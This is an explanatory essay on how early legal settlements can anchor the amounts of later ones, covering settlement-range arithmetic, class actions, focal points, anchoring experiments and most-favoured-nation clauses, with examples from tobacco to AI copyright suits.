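# How Early Legal Settlements Set the Price of Later Harms, from Tobacco to AI

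## What is a settlement, and what determines its amount?

A settlement is an agreement that ends a legal claim, usually in return for payment and without an admission of fault. In the United States, far more lawsuits end in a settlement than in a verdict. When a product or technology causes a new kind of harm, nobody knows at first what a claim over it is worth, so the first company to settle has little to compare its figure to. Later claimants, defendants and judges may then start from that figure. It becomes a focal price if they come to treat it as the expected amount for similar claims. People have argued that this happened with tobacco, opioids, online privacy and social media, and now make the same argument about artificial intelligence (AI). A settlement has no legal force over anyone outside it, so evidence is needed to show whether it affects later amounts.

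### A contract in place of a verdict

An ordinary settlement is legally a private contract. Prescott and Spier (2016), in *A Comprehensive Theory of Civil Settlement*, describe a typical exchange in which the defendant pays and the claimant drops the case, signs a release, or both. The release lists the claims the claimant gives up for good. One release may cover only a company's conduct up to a certain date, while another also covers related products and people who have not yet sued. A defendant will pay more for the wider release, so two settlements for the same sum can put different prices on the same harm.

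About 90% of cases in state courts and over 99% in federal courts end without a trial, according to Shavell (2026) in *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare*. These figures overstate the share of cases that settle, as Shavell points out, because they include cases that claimants drop and cases that judges dismiss or transfer to other courts. They also leave out the many disputes that people settle before anyone files a suit. Prescott and Spier cite a study of 385,000 motor and general liability insurance claims, in which about 12% led to a lawsuit or to litigation spending by the insurer and about 0.6% reached a trial or arbitration.

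Civil trials in the federal courts have been growing rarer for decades. The U.S. Courts table *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken* shows that 407,379 civil cases ended in fiscal year 2025, of which 1,681, or 0.4%, ended during or after a trial, compared with 4.3% in 1990. The 2025 percentage probably exaggerates the decline, because courts closed more than 160,000 coordinated mass claims that year, which raised the total. But the number of cases that reached trial also fell, from 9,263 to 1,681.

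### The settlement range

The two sides usually settle because a trial would cost money that they could instead keep and divide. Let *p* be the claimant's chance of winning, *D* the damages a court would award if the claimant won, *c*₁ the claimant's cost of going to trial and *c*₂ the defendant's. On average, a trial brings the claimant *pD* and costs *c*₁, so the claimant does better with any offer above *pD* − *c*₁. The defendant expects to pay *pD* in damages and *c*₂ in costs, so the defendant does better with any deal below *pD* + *c*₂. The amounts between these limits are the settlement range.

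Suppose a claimant has a 40% chance of winning $1,000,000, and a trial would cost each side $100,000. The expected award is $400,000. The claimant will accept anything above $300,000, and the defendant will pay anything below $500,000. The $200,000 between those limits equals their combined trial costs, which they save by settling. A settlement of $400,000 splits the saving equally, while one of $310,000 gives the defendant $190,000 of it.

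The formula assumes that each side pays its own lawyers, as is usual in American courts. It counts only future costs, because money already spent is gone whether or not the case settles. So if nothing else changes, the range shrinks as a trial gets closer.

It also assumes that the claimant would go to trial. If the damages in the example were only $200,000, the expected award would be $80,000, less than the $100,000 cost of a trial. In Shavell's model the defendant would then pay nothing, because the threat to sue is not credible. The prospect of settling can also lead people to bring claims they would not otherwise bring. In another of Shavell's examples, a victim must spend $45,000 on preparation before either bargaining or trial, and would gain only $40,000 from a trial after paying trial costs. This victim would not pursue the claim if a trial were the only way to get paid, but would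 if they expected a $90,000 settlement. Expected settlement amounts therefore affect how many cases are brought.

Risk aversion widens the settlement range further. Prescott and Spier give the example of an even chance of winning $500,000, with trial costs of $30,000 a side, which produces a range of $220,000 to $280,000. With the degree of caution they assume, each party would also give up about $16,000 to avoid the gamble, which stretches the range to roughly $204,000 to $296,000. On their measure, doubling the stakes quadruples the amount a cautious party would give up, so risk aversion matters most in the largest cases.

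So far the two sides have agreed about *p*. Often they don't, and then each works out its limit from its own estimate. This is the $1,000,000 claim again, still with $100,000 of costs on each side:

| Claimant's estimate of *p* | Defendant's estimate of *p* | Least the claimant accepts | Most the defendant pays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | $200,000 | $600,000 | Wide range |
| 40% | 40% | $300,000 | $500,000 | The basic example |
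| 45% | 35% | $350,000 | $450,000 | Narrower range |
| 50% | 30% | $400,000 | $400,000 | A single point |
| 60% | 30% | $500,000 | $400,000 | No range |

The range of possible settlements widens when both sides are pessimistic about their own chances and narrows when both are optimistic. Optimism rules out a deal once the gap between the two estimates, multiplied by *D*, exceeds the combined costs. In this example, the threshold is 20 percentage points. For a $10 million claim with the same costs, it would be two points. Costs do rise with the stakes, but more slowly. Prescott and Spier cite an analysis of federal civil cases in which a 1% increase in the stakes went with a 0.25% increase in total spending.

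Lawyers tend to be optimistic. *Pretrial negotiations under optimism* (2019) reports a survey that asked American lawyers how likely they were to reach their own minimum goal in a case set for trial, then checked the outcomes. Even those with ten or more years of experience overestimated their chances by 9% on average. Optimism doesn't by itself lead to a trial. Depoorter and De Mot (2022), in *Optimism & Expenditures*, argue that an optimistic party sees more at stake and so plans to spend more, which raises *c*₁ and *c*₂ and can widen the settlement range again. The net effect depends on whether the optimism or the planned spending grows faster.

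The arithmetic above gives only a range of possible settlements. In the basic example, any amount between $300,000 and $500,000 is better than a trial for both sides, and nothing in the law or the odds favours $420,000 over $350,000. Prescott and Spier attribute the final figure to bargaining strength, tactics and each side's reputation for toughness. Shavell assumes a figure, taking the $90,000 used above from a range of $40,000 to $165,000. An earlier settlement could lead the parties to a particular amount, either as a focal point (an outcome people choose because each expects the others to choose it) or as an anchor (a number seen earlier that pulls a later estimate towards it).

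### When thousands of people have the same claim

The range describes a dispute between one claimant and one defendant. New kinds of harm usually involve a company and many people, and American law has several ways of handling their claims together.

In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. Under Rule 23, the federal rule on class actions, a judge must first certify the class by finding that it is too large for everyone to sue together, that its members share questions of law or fact, that the named claimants have typical claims, and that they will represent the rest fairly. For a class seeking money, the shared questions must also outweigh the individual ones. The committee notes on Rule 23 in the U.S. Code (2021) explain that the result binds every member, whether or not it favours them. The exception is an opt-out, a member who leaves the class,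 takes no payment and keeps the right to sue alone.

Hardly any class members opt out of a settlement. *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), a study by staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, used data on 149 consumer settlements from seven large firms that administer them. Only 0.01% of the people who received a notice opted out. Where members had to file a claim to get paid, the median share who did so was 9%. Most of the others gave up their legal claims and received nothing. Their silence doesn't show that they approved of the terms, because many may not have understood the notice. When the FTC staff showed sample notices to an online panel, fewer than half understood that the email concerned a class settlement or a refund.

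Serious injuries differ too much from person to person for most class actions, so people bring their own suits. A panel of federal judges can send all the suits on one subject to a single judge for the stages before trial. This is coordinated mass litigation, which the courts call "multidistrict litigation." Each suit is supposed to return to its original court for trial, but very few do. By 30 September 2025, according to the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Statistical Analysis of Multidistrict Litigation Under 28 U.S.C. § 1407*, this system had taken in 1,309,868 suits since 1968. Of these, 1,095,072 had ended in the coordinating court by settlement, dismissal or other means, and the panel had sent 17,678 back for trial. Another 197,118 were pending in 158 groups, one of which gathers copyright suits against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Multidistrict litigation can also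 include class actions, and 107 of the 158 groups included class claims.

A judge with ten thousand similar suits cannot try them all, but can try a few. These test cases, called bellwether trials, help both sides estimate what the remaining suits are worth by giving them evidence about *p* and *D*. Suppose claimants put their chances of winning a $1,000,000 claim at 60% and the company puts them at 30%, so that no deal is possible. If a run of test verdicts brings both estimates to 45%, a settlement range opens from $350,000 to $550,000. The verdicts do not decide the other cases, but *Bellwether Trials*, a guide from Stanford's Rhode Center, notes the objection that drawing conclusions from them denies the remaining claimants individual consideration. A handful of unusually strong or weak test cases will also mislead both sides about the rest.

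A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue a company on the state's behalf, for example for breaking consumer-protection law or to recover costs that fell on public services. Because the state is the claimant, there is no class to certify and there are no class members to opt out. Attorneys general often seek penalties and changes in how the company operates, as well as compensation, and dozens of states may negotiate together. Their settlements commonly take the form of a consent judgment, which a judge enters as a court order and can enforce as one. Private claimants may still have their own suits over the same conduct, so settling with the states may not end the company's litigation.

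### Damages without proof of loss

In an ordinary injury claim, *D* depends on what the claimant lost. Some laws instead set statutory damages, a fixed sum or range for each violation, which the defendant owes without proof of the actual loss. Legislatures use them where a harm is real but hard to measure, such as a breach of privacy or the copying of a book. Copyright law's statutory damages lay behind the authors' settlement with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models.

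When a law sets damages per violation, combining many small claims can lead to a large settlement. Suppose a privacy law sets damages at $1,000 per violation, and a company broke it once for each of two million users. One user with a 5% chance of winning has a claim worth $50 on average, and no lawyer would take it to trial. If all the users sue as one class, the possible award is $2 billion. At the same 5% chance, the expected award is $100 million. If a trial would cost each side $10 million, the settlement range is $90 million to $110 million, or $45 to $55 per user.

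That range is too narrow because it is calculated as if the company were indifferent to risk. A firm that could not survive a $2 billion judgment would pay well over $110 million to remove a one-in-twenty chance of it, and the class's lawyers know this. The class members have far less to fear from losing, so the upper limit moves much further than the lower one, leaving much more of the outcome to bargaining. Dividing the settlement by the number of users gives what looks like a price per violation, but that figure may depend more on the defendant's finances than on the harm.

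### Why a settlement is not a precedent

A precedent is a court's ruling on a question of law that lower courts in the same system must follow in later cases. A settlement contains no such ruling, because the parties stop before a judge decides who is right. A judge must approve a class settlement, but only decides whether its terms are fair, reasonable and adequate for the class members, not whether the company broke the law. A jury's verdict does not set a precedent on amounts either. If one jury awards a claimant $5 million, the next jury does not have to award anything.

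After the first settlement in a new field, the next defendant can still argue that the law does not cover the harm at all, and the next claimant can still ask for ten times as much. Settling can also keep a precedent from forming. Prescott and Spier observe that a ruling may have value to outsiders, but that two parties deciding whether to settle have no reason to consider outsiders' interests. If every early case settles, years can pass without a court deciding whether companies are liable for the new harm. Negotiators then have to guess at *p* without a ruling, and the amounts that others have paid may be their most concrete information.

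## How can one settlement change the amount of the next?

An earlier settlement could change what later parties agree to in at least five ways. Negotiators may settle on the earlier amount because it is the obvious figure (coordination), or learn from it how worried the defendant is (information). Their estimates may shift towards it (anchoring). They may think a different amount would be unfair (norms), or the earlier deal may contain a clause that applies to later ones (contract). More than one of these can happen in the same case, but they don't all have the same effects.

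The claimant in the earlier example has a 40% chance of winning $1,000,000 and a settlement range of $300,000 to $500,000. Someone with a similar claim might have already settled for $450,000, which is inside that range, or for $600,000, which is more than this defendant would pay to avoid a trial. The first claimant could have got $600,000 because the case was stronger, the release was wider or the company was more afraid of a jury.

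### Coordination: an obvious figure to agree on

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, considers bargains in which each side would rather concede than have no deal. Either side could get more by insisting, but each suspects that the other would eventually concede, so neither has a convincing reason to hold out for one amount rather than another. What each side accepts depends on what it expects the other to accept. Schelling argues that these expectations meet at a focal point, a figure that stands out to both sides.

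He tried the idea on small, informal samples. He asked 40 people to claim a share of $100 without talking to their partner, with nothing for either if their claims totaled more than $100. Thirty-six claimed $50. In another puzzle, one person had lost $16 and another had found it, and again both would get nothing if they claimed too much. A mediator suggested $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder, and all 15 people who answered took the suggestion. They had no reason to think that the mediator had worked out the right answer, but each knew that the other had heard the suggestion.

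Litigants can talk to each other, which makes it easier to agree on a figure other than the focal point. Schelling thought that focal points still influence open negotiations, though less strongly. He gave the examples of strikes and international debts, where one settlement often sets a pattern that later negotiators follow almost by default. He wrote that the influence of precedent "greatly exceeds its logical importance or legal force". He based this on observation rather than experiment, and he accepted that similar circumstances explain some of the similar outcomes.

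A focal point also gives a negotiator a reason to stop conceding. If the last claimant got $450,000, a claimant who comes down from $490,000 can cite that settlement and refuse to go lower. A claimant who comes down to $437,000 has no such reason to stop, so the defendant will expect a further concession.

In the example, an earlier settlement of $450,000 leads the parties to settle for $450,000 when they might otherwise have agreed on $400,000. The settlement range stays the same, and the defendant still does $50,000 better than at trial. The parties wouldn't match an earlier settlement of $600,000, because the defendant would rather go to trial than pay that much.

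A single known settlement should also influence the next one more than three known settlements for different amounts would, because people tend to converge on an option that is unique. When Schelling gave people a map with one house and many crossroads and asked them to meet without communicating, most went to the house. When the map had several houses and one crossroads, most went to the crossroads. The parties may also disagree about which figure is obvious, since they can express the same deal as a total, an amount per person or a share of the defendant's revenue. Schelling suggested that much of a negotiator's skill goes into choosing the comparison before the bargaining starts.

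### Information: what later claimants learn from a payment

People can also infer a company's estimate of *p* from what it paid. A defendant who put *p* at 40% would not pay more than $500,000 to avoid the trial in the example. If it paid an earlier claimant $600,000 for the same kind of injury, it must have put *p* at 50% or more, or had some other reason to avoid a trial. A claimant who decides that *p* is 50% will refuse anything below $400,000, and a defendant who holds that estimate will pay up to $600,000, so the settlement range moves up by $100,000. The claimant would learn much less from an earlier payment of $450,000, which rules out an estimate below 35% but not one of 40%.

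In *Revelation and Suppression of Private Information in Settlement-Bargaining Models*, Daughety and Reinganum (2014) describe their model of two people suing the same company in turn. Only the company knows how likely it is to be found liable. In the first suit, the companies with the lowest chance of losing go to trial and the others settle. The second claimant can therefore infer from a settlement that the company is not among those least likely to lose, and adjust her demand. She may not have known that the company caused her injury until she heard about the first suit. In the model, she is most likely to find out if the first case goes to trial, less likely if it settles on public terms, and least likely if the settlement is confidential. Companies will therefore pay more for a confidential settlement, so the first claimant can demand more.

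Bregant, Robbennolt and Winship (2022) found in *Perceptions of Settlement* that lay people also tend to regard defendants who settle as responsible.

A defendant who expects more suits may also pay to keep a damaging verdict off the record. Daughety and Reinganum summarise a 1993 model by the economists Yeon-Koo Che and Jong Goo Yi, in which one defendant faces a series of claimants and makes each an offer. A settlement in the first case leaves the defendant's chance of losing the next one unchanged. A trial raises that chance if the claimant wins and lowers it if the defendant wins, and the defendant's later offers change with it. Che and Yi found that a defendant whose chance of losing is above a threshold offers more in the first case, to avoid a trial. Below the threshold, the defendant offers less and goes to trial more often, because a win would make the later cases cheaper.

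This makes early settlements a poor guide to the value of a single injury. Suppose the company in the example would pay $150,000 extra to avoid a verdict that could affect its other cases. Its maximum in the first case is then $650,000, so it could settle for $600,000 while still putting *p* at 40%. A later claimant who inferred a 50% chance from the $600,000 would be mistaken. The last claimant in the series could not expect the extra payment, since the company would have no later cases to protect.

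The first case can make the next one cheaper to bring. Lawyers can use their fee to finance another suit, and if the documents from the first case are public, they don't have to pay to obtain them again. If this cuts the next claimant's trial cost from $100,000 to $50,000, the minimum she would accept to settle rises from $300,000 to $350,000, regardless of how much the first claimant received. Some people whose claims were too small to justify a trial can now make a credible threat to sue.

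### Anchoring: a number that shifts the estimates

An anchor is a number that can change a negotiator's estimate even when it is irrelevant and should have no effect. A lawyer who hears "$600,000" before estimating what a different client's injury is worth may arrive at a higher figure than if nobody had mentioned the number. Psychologists have produced this effect in experiments, though negotiators with money at stake may be less susceptible.

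Suppose an earlier settlement moves both sides' estimates of the expected award a quarter of the way towards its amount. A settlement of $450,000 raises the estimate from $400,000 to $412,500 and shifts the range to between $312,500 and $512,500. A settlement of $600,000 raises the estimate to $450,000 and shifts the range to between $350,000 and $550,000. So a figure too high to be a focal point can still raise the next settlement, and in this calculation it raises it by more than the lower figure does.

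An earlier settlement may affect the two sides differently, because the company's lawyers may have handled hundreds of similar claims while the claimant has only one. If the $600,000 settlement changes only the claimant's estimate, the range of amounts both sides would accept narrows to between $350,000 and $500,000. A larger change in the claimant's estimate alone could leave no amount that both would accept.

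### Norms: an amount people think is fair

A claimant may reject $400,000 just because someone with the same injury got $450,000. Even a claimant who estimates *p* and *D* accurately can feel cheated. The lawyer also has a reason to refuse. *Settlement Malpractice*, a University of Chicago Law Review article on lawyers' mistakes in settling cases, gives as one example of a bad deal a settlement well below the "going rate" for similar cases. A judge who reviews a class settlement has no verdict to compare it with, and may ask what similar classes received. Mediators may do the same when they suggest a figure.

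Glover (2012), in *The Federal Rules of Civil Settlement*, argues that this reliance on past deals is growing as trials become rarer. Lawyers have long said that people bargain "in the shadow of the law", meaning they settle for roughly what a court would award. Glover worries that they increasingly bargain in the shadow of earlier settlements. If a company overpaid in one case because litigation was expensive, or underpaid because the claimant was poor, the error can carry over into other cases.

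If the claimant in the example will accept nothing less than the earlier amount, an earlier settlement of $450,000 narrows the range of possible settlements to between $450,000 and $500,000. An earlier settlement of $600,000 leaves no range, because the defendant will pay at most $500,000. The two sides go to trial and spend the $200,000 that a deal would have saved. If the earlier amount was $450,000 and the defendant also considers it fair and refuses to pay more, they can settle only for that amount. In practice, people's sense of fairness is rarely this rigid, and a claimant who needs the money soon may accept less.

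### Why people hear about the highest settlements

Depoorter (2010) argues in *Law in the Shadow of Bargaining* that although many settlements are confidential, lawyers still hear about them from colleagues, specialist reporters, professional organisations and the press. They are more likely to hear about a settlement that was unusually high for the claim. Lawyers' organisations publicise deals that help their members' cases, and lobby groups publicise extravagant ones to persuade legislators to act. Bachar similarly observes in *Coercive Settlements* that the media report lucrative negotiated settlements and ignore those that powerful defendants offer on a take-it-or-leave-it basis.

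Depoorter argues that ambitious lawyers then use these high settlements as the minimum for their next clients. Suppose five claims like the one in the example settle for $300,000, $350,000, $400,000, $450,000 and $500,000. The average is $400,000, but if only the top two become known, other claimants will think such claims settle for $450,000 or more. If they all refuse to accept less, the next group of settlements will fall between $450,000 and $500,000, and the best-known of those will be higher still.

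By itself, this process can't push settlements above $500,000, because the defendant would then prefer a trial. In the last step of Depoorter's account, that limit rises because judges and juries also come to see the high settlements as the proper value of such claims, which raises expected awards and makes defendants willing to pay more. This is the weakest part of the argument. Federal evidence rules generally stop parties from using settlements to prove what a claim is worth, so jurors would mostly have to learn the figures outside court. Judges do hear them in settlement conferences. In Depoorter's survey, which Glover quotes, 65% of lawyers agreed that mentioning favourable settlements in similar cases helps at such a conference. This shows that lawyers think the tactic works, but not that it changes what judges recommend.

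Some evidence from jury awards, rather than settlements, suggests that high past figures make claimants more demanding. Daughety and Reinganum describe a 2013 study in which the economist Seth Seabury compared awards with the average in similar cases in the same jurisdiction in an earlier year. Where past awards were higher, current awards were lower. The explanation that best fitted his data was that large awards encourage people with weaker cases to go to trial instead of settling. On this evidence, claimants ask for more after a large award, but the amounts don't keep rising because juries award less in the weaker cases.

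### Contract: clauses that tie later deals to earlier ones

A most-favoured-nation clause works through a legal obligation, whereas the other four routes depend on how later negotiators respond. The clause promises people who settle early that if the defendant later settles with someone else for more, they will receive the difference.

*The Use of Most-Favored-Nation Clauses in Settlement of Litigation* (Spier 2003) explains why a company might want to promise early settlers that it will top up their payments if it later offers others more, even though this could oblige it to pay more. In Spier's model, a company faces many claimants, each of whom knows what a court would award her on average. The company knows only how these amounts are spread across the group. It can make one offer early and another just before trial. Once some people with weaker claims have accepted the early offer, the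 company will want to offer more to those who remain. Claimants can foresee this, so many with weak claims wait too. If the early settlements contain the clause, a higher second offer would oblige the company to top up all of them, so it no longer wants to raise its offer and claimants gain nothing by waiting.

Spier gives a numerical example, in which the amounts can be read as thousands of dollars. The average expected award is $100,000, a trial costs the two sides $40,000 between them, and delay costs them another $10,000. Without the clause, 49% of claimants settle early, 42% settle just before trial and 9% go to trial. With the clause, 83% settle early and 17% go to trial. Trials nearly double, but the saving on delay exceeds the cost of the extra trials by about $200 a claim. The company also offers claimants $5,000 less.

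In this model, the clause always benefits the company and sometimes benefits claimants. The company offers more than it would without the clause if claims slightly stronger than the last one to settle are more common than slightly weaker ones, and less if they are less common, as in the example above. Spier adds that the clause also weakens the incentive to prevent the harm, because it reduces the company's total bill.

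*Exploiting Future Settlements* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2002) gives the bargaining power to the claimants instead. Two people sue in turn, and each makes a demand that the defendant accepts or rejects. Here the early claimant is the one who wants the clause. Because she may receive a top-up later, she has less reason to exaggerate her demand, so the defendant rejects it less often. The clause leaves the defendant no better or worse off. The later claimant never gains from it, and she loses if her claim is stronger than the first, because the defendant has to pay twice for any increase. Both models can apply to the same litigation. Daughety and Reinganum suggest that the first states to settle with the tobacco companies used these clauses to profit from later deals, while the clause in the later national agreement helped to keep the other states in it. Meta's 2026 settlement over teenagers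 includes terms of this kind to try to bind its rivals.

Suppose that ten people have settled with the company in the example for $450,000 each, all with the clause. If it now pays another claimant $460,000, it also owes each of the ten $10,000, for a total of $560,000, which is more than it expects a trial to cost. The most it would pay the new claimant therefore drops from $500,000 to about $454,500. Someone with a 60% chance of winning would normally settle for between $500,000 and $700,000, but the company would now offer no more than about $472,700, so the case goes to trial. If the earlier settlements were for $600,000, the clause would make no difference to the basic example, because no deal in its range would exceed that amount.

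Most-favoured-nation clauses usually apply to settlements and not to court judgments. In 2000, five record labels sued MP3.com, an online music service, for copyright infringement. Four of them settled for a reported $20 million each, with such clauses in their agreements. Universal refused to settle and obtained a $50 million judgment. Spier reports that the parties had negotiated this sum in the judge's chambers on the eve of a trial over damages, and that the other four labels argued unsuccessfully that it was a settlement covered by their clauses.

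### How to tell the routes apart

This table gives the settlement range in the basic example after each earlier settlement, under the assumptions used above:

| Route | After $450,000 | After $600,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | $300,000–$500,000, with a deal at $450,000 | $300,000–$500,000, with no particular figure favoured |
| Information (the claimant takes the payment as a sign of *p*, and the defendant shares that estimate) | Little change | $400,000–$600,000 |
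| Anchoring (both sides move a quarter of the way) | $312,500–$512,500 | $350,000–$550,000 |
| Norms (the claimant accepts nothing less) | $450,000–$500,000 | No range |
| Contract (ten earlier claimants have the clause) | $300,000–$454,500 | $300,000–$500,000 |

Similar settlement amounts are not enough to show that one settlement influenced another. Two people with the same injury, the same evidence and the same defendant should settle for similar amounts even if neither has heard of the other. There is evidence of influence only if later amounts follow the earlier one more closely than the strength of the claims can explain. The best tests are cases where the claims differ but the amounts don't, or where similar claims follow different first settlements.

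If coordination is responsible, later settlements should cluster at exactly the earlier amount or use the same formula. The clustering should weaken once several different amounts are known, and disappear when the earlier amount is so high or low that one side would rather go to trial. If anchoring is responsible, later settlements should fall between the earlier amount and what the parties would otherwise have agreed to, even when the earlier case has little in common with the new one.

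If settlements affect later ones by providing information, the effect should be largest when the same company is the defendant and no case has yet gone to trial. After several verdicts, another settlement adds less information and should have little effect. A surprisingly low payment should also reduce later settlements, just as a surprisingly high one raises them. If earlier settlements instead set a norm that claimants treat as a minimum, more negotiations should fail after an unusually high settlement. An unusually low one should have little effect, since claimants have no reason to insist on it. Depoorter's argument also implies that high settlements have more effect than low ones, because fewer people hear about the low ones.

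A most-favoured-nation clause, which entitles earlier claimants to a top-up if the company later settles for more, is the easiest route to identify because its written terms determine any top-up. The company will probably keep later settlements at or below the earlier amount unless it decides that the top-up is worth paying, and the claimants with the strongest cases will probably go to trial. The clause doesn't directly affect a company that did not sign it, so if that company pays the same amount, the explanation must be one of the other routes or the similarity of the claims.

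## How strong is the evidence that earlier figures pull later ones?

Anyone can check a settlement agreement for a most-favoured-nation clause, but the other four routes by which one settlement might change the next depend on what negotiators think. Most of the evidence on those four therefore comes from experiments in which researchers give different people the same case with different numbers attached. These experiments show convincingly that a number can change what one person thinks a claim is worth. There is less evidence that it changes a bargain between two sides, and none of the studies below traces the effect of one real settlement on the next.

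### Jurors and judges

Chapman and Bornstein (1996) gave 56 mock jurors a case in which a woman blamed her contraceptive pills for her ovarian cancer. Everyone read the same facts, but the sum she asked for varied. The average award was about $990 when she asked for $100, $36,000 when she asked for $20,000, $440,000 when she asked for $5 million and $490,000 when she asked for $1 billion. According to figures in The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?*, jurors' average belief that the defendant had caused the illness also rose, from 26.4% when she asked for $20,000 to 43.9% when she asked for $5 million. So asking for more raised their estimates of both *p*, her chance of winning, and *D*, the damages.

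The effect levels off. Raising the request from $20,000 to $5 million multiplied the average award by 12, but raising it from there to $1 billion added only about a tenth. Very high requests can backfire. Plaintiff Magazine's *The psychology of asking a jury for a damage award* describes an experiment by Marti and Wissler in which mock jurors awarded more after a request for $15 million than after one for $1.5 million, but reacted badly to one for $25 million. Some lawyers and scholars believe that a demand must pass what *Countering the Plaintiff's Anchor* (Campbell, Chao and colleagues, 2016) calls a "straight-face" test. An earlier settlement usually passes, because a company has actually paid it.

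Numbers affect judges as well as jurors, despite judges' training. In a 2001 study, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich described an injury case to federal magistrate judges and asked what they would award. Some judges first had to rule on the defendant's motion to dismiss, which argued that the claim fell short of the $75,000 minimum for a federal court to hear it. The motion had no merit, because the injuries were obviously worth more. According to the legal news site Above the Law, the 66 judges who saw no motion awarded an average of $1.25 million, and the 50 who ruled on it awarded an average of $882,000. *Anchoring's Absurd Influence on Judging* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2026) found that even a street address influenced the numeric judgments of 563 judges.

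Rachlinski also asked Canadian trial judges to set damages for pain and suffering, after reminding half of them that the law capped such damages at $300,000. LexBlog's *Anchors Aweigh* (2014) reports that the judges who got the reminder awarded about $100,000 on average, twice as much as the others.

These results give a rough idea of the pull's strength. The motion to dismiss moved the average award about 31% of the way from $1.25 million to $75,000. The reminder about the cap moved it about 20% of the way from $50,000 to $300,000. The earlier example, in which a previous settlement moved both sides' estimates a quarter of the way, falls between the two. But no fixed percentage would fit every case, since a request for $1 billion moved Chapman and Bornstein's jurors hardly any of the way.

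Of these tests, the one closest to a settlement was informal. At a 2008 meeting of the American Bar Association, judges took an instant survey about a teacher who had lost an arm in an accident. Half were told that the teacher had offered to settle for $100,000, and half that the offer was $10 million. ABA Journal's *‘Cognitive Traps’ Ensnare Judges Taking Instant Survey* (2008) reports that most of those given the lower offer thought a judge would value the pain and suffering at between $500,000 and $2 million. Most of those given the higher offer chose a range of $1 million to $5 million. A hundredfold difference in the offers roughly doubled the estimates. Anchoring may not explain the whole effect, because a claimant who would take $100,000 may know that the claim is weak. The survey also tested the teacher's own offer, not a completed settlement with somebody else.

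Proposing a different number may not cancel the effect of the first. Rachlinski and his co-authors, writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, explain why such counter-anchors tend to fail and why reasonable anchors have more influence than absurd ones. If they are right, when a claimant cites a plausible earlier settlement, a defence lawyer can't fully offset its effect by citing a lower one.

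### Caps that raise the price

A legal cap on damages is like a published settlement in that both sides can know the figure before they bargain. Robbennolt and Studebaker (1999) tested caps on punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate the victim, and found that mock jurors awarded more when the cap was higher. In a 1997 experiment, Saks and colleagues found that telling mock jurors about a cap sometimes made awards for pain and suffering larger and more variable, the opposite of what legislators intend.

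Babcock and Pogarsky studied the effect on bargaining by having participants play claimant and defendant. In their 1999 experiment, a cap on damages below the likely value of the claim made settlement more common because it left the two sides less to disagree about. In a follow-up, they set the cap far above the claim's value, where it should have made no difference. Pairs who knew about this cap settled less often than pairs with no cap, and those who did settle agreed on higher amounts. The researchers concluded that the cap had raised the claimants' estimates more than the defendants'.

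This is the lopsided shift described earlier, in which a number changes only the claimant's estimate and narrows the settlement range. The experiment is also the most useful one here for judging what an unusually high settlement might do. It suggests that later claimants who settle would get more, but that fewer would settle.

### Showing jurors what others awarded

Jurors get little guidance on how much to award for pain, and the dollar scale has no upper limit. Some judges and scholars have proposed telling them what earlier juries awarded in similar cases. Bavli and Mozer tested this in 2019 in *The Effects of Comparable-Case Guidance on Awards for Pain and Suffering*, with a randomised trial of 5,458 people recruited online and a follow-up with 2,521 more.

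Each participant read one of two cases. Some set punitive damages against a carmaker that had concealed a defect in its airbags, in a case where a driver had suffered a severe brain injury. Others set an amount for the pain and suffering of a 29-year-old woman who had developed a cancer she was unlikely to survive, in a case where a company had dumped waste in a river. Control groups received only the facts and the legal instructions. Everyone else also learned what juries had awarded in earlier similar cases, as an average, a range or a list of five amounts. The instructions told them that this was only guidance, which they could ignore.

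In the control group, which had no guidance, the middle half of awards for pain and suffering ran from $50,000 to $5 million. Information about earlier cases made extreme awards rarer, with 0.9% of those who saw earlier awards setting punitive damages above $50 million, compared with 5.2% of the control group. When the earlier awards centred on what people would have chosen anyway, the median award stayed about the same.

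Bavli and Mozer also deliberately supplied misleading figures, like those a court might supply if it picked the wrong cases for comparison. Earlier awards that were too low brought new ones down, and in the follow-up, earlier awards about three times too high pushed new ones up. Closely grouped figures had more effect than scattered ones. Earlier punitive awards of $50,000 to $100,000 lowered new awards more than those of $1,000 to $1 million did, although both sets had a median of $100,000.

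Bavli and Mozer conclude that the guidance makes awards more accurate, because the reduction in spread far outweighs the bias. That is a fair conclusion about how to instruct juries, but participants in the experiment also followed earlier awards from cases that weren't comparable. This may have been sensible, since a juror could normally learn something about what a case is worth from five verdicts. The experiment therefore can't separate anchoring from information. Participants also decided alone rather than as a jury, and they saw jury awards, not settlements.

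The weaker effect of scattered figures fits the earlier prediction that a focal price loses its hold once several different amounts are known.

### Negotiators who choose their own comparisons

In most negotiations, each side picks its own similar cases because no judge provides a list. Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996) studied this in pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. They asked union and school board presidents which districts they considered comparable to their own, then looked up what those districts paid.

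The districts that the unions named for comparison paid teachers on average about $700 a year more than the ones that the boards named. That difference was roughly 2.4% of a teacher's salary, or about half the average annual rise, which was less than 5%. Strikes were about 50% more common where the two lists differed by $1,000 than where they matched.

This is the closest field evidence, because experienced negotiators were dealing with real money and real strikes, but it is still a correlation. A union and a board that already distrust each other may have more strikes and choose more extreme comparisons. Experiments on mock lawsuits support the idea that people's roles distort their judgement. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, reviews this work on "self-serving bias", a litigant's mistaken belief that the court will favour their side, and reports that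 neither experience nor attempts to correct the bias generally remove it.

On this evidence, a long list of earlier settlements can make agreement harder, because each side can find a precedent it likes. This is another reason to expect the first settlement over a new kind of harm to influence later ones more than the fifth or tenth does.

### What people infer when a defendant settles

If a payment works as information, its effect depends on what people infer from it. The finding by Bregant and colleagues that the public tends to hold settling defendants responsible came first from a survey of 265 people, each of whom read a news report about one settled case. They rated the defendant's responsibility at 5.02 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 was neutral. When asked to explain in their own words why the defendant had settled, 29% of those who gave a usable answer said the defendant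 was responsible. Fear of losing, hope of a lighter punishment and worry about publicity each came up in 27% of answers, and the cost or difficulty of a trial in 14%.

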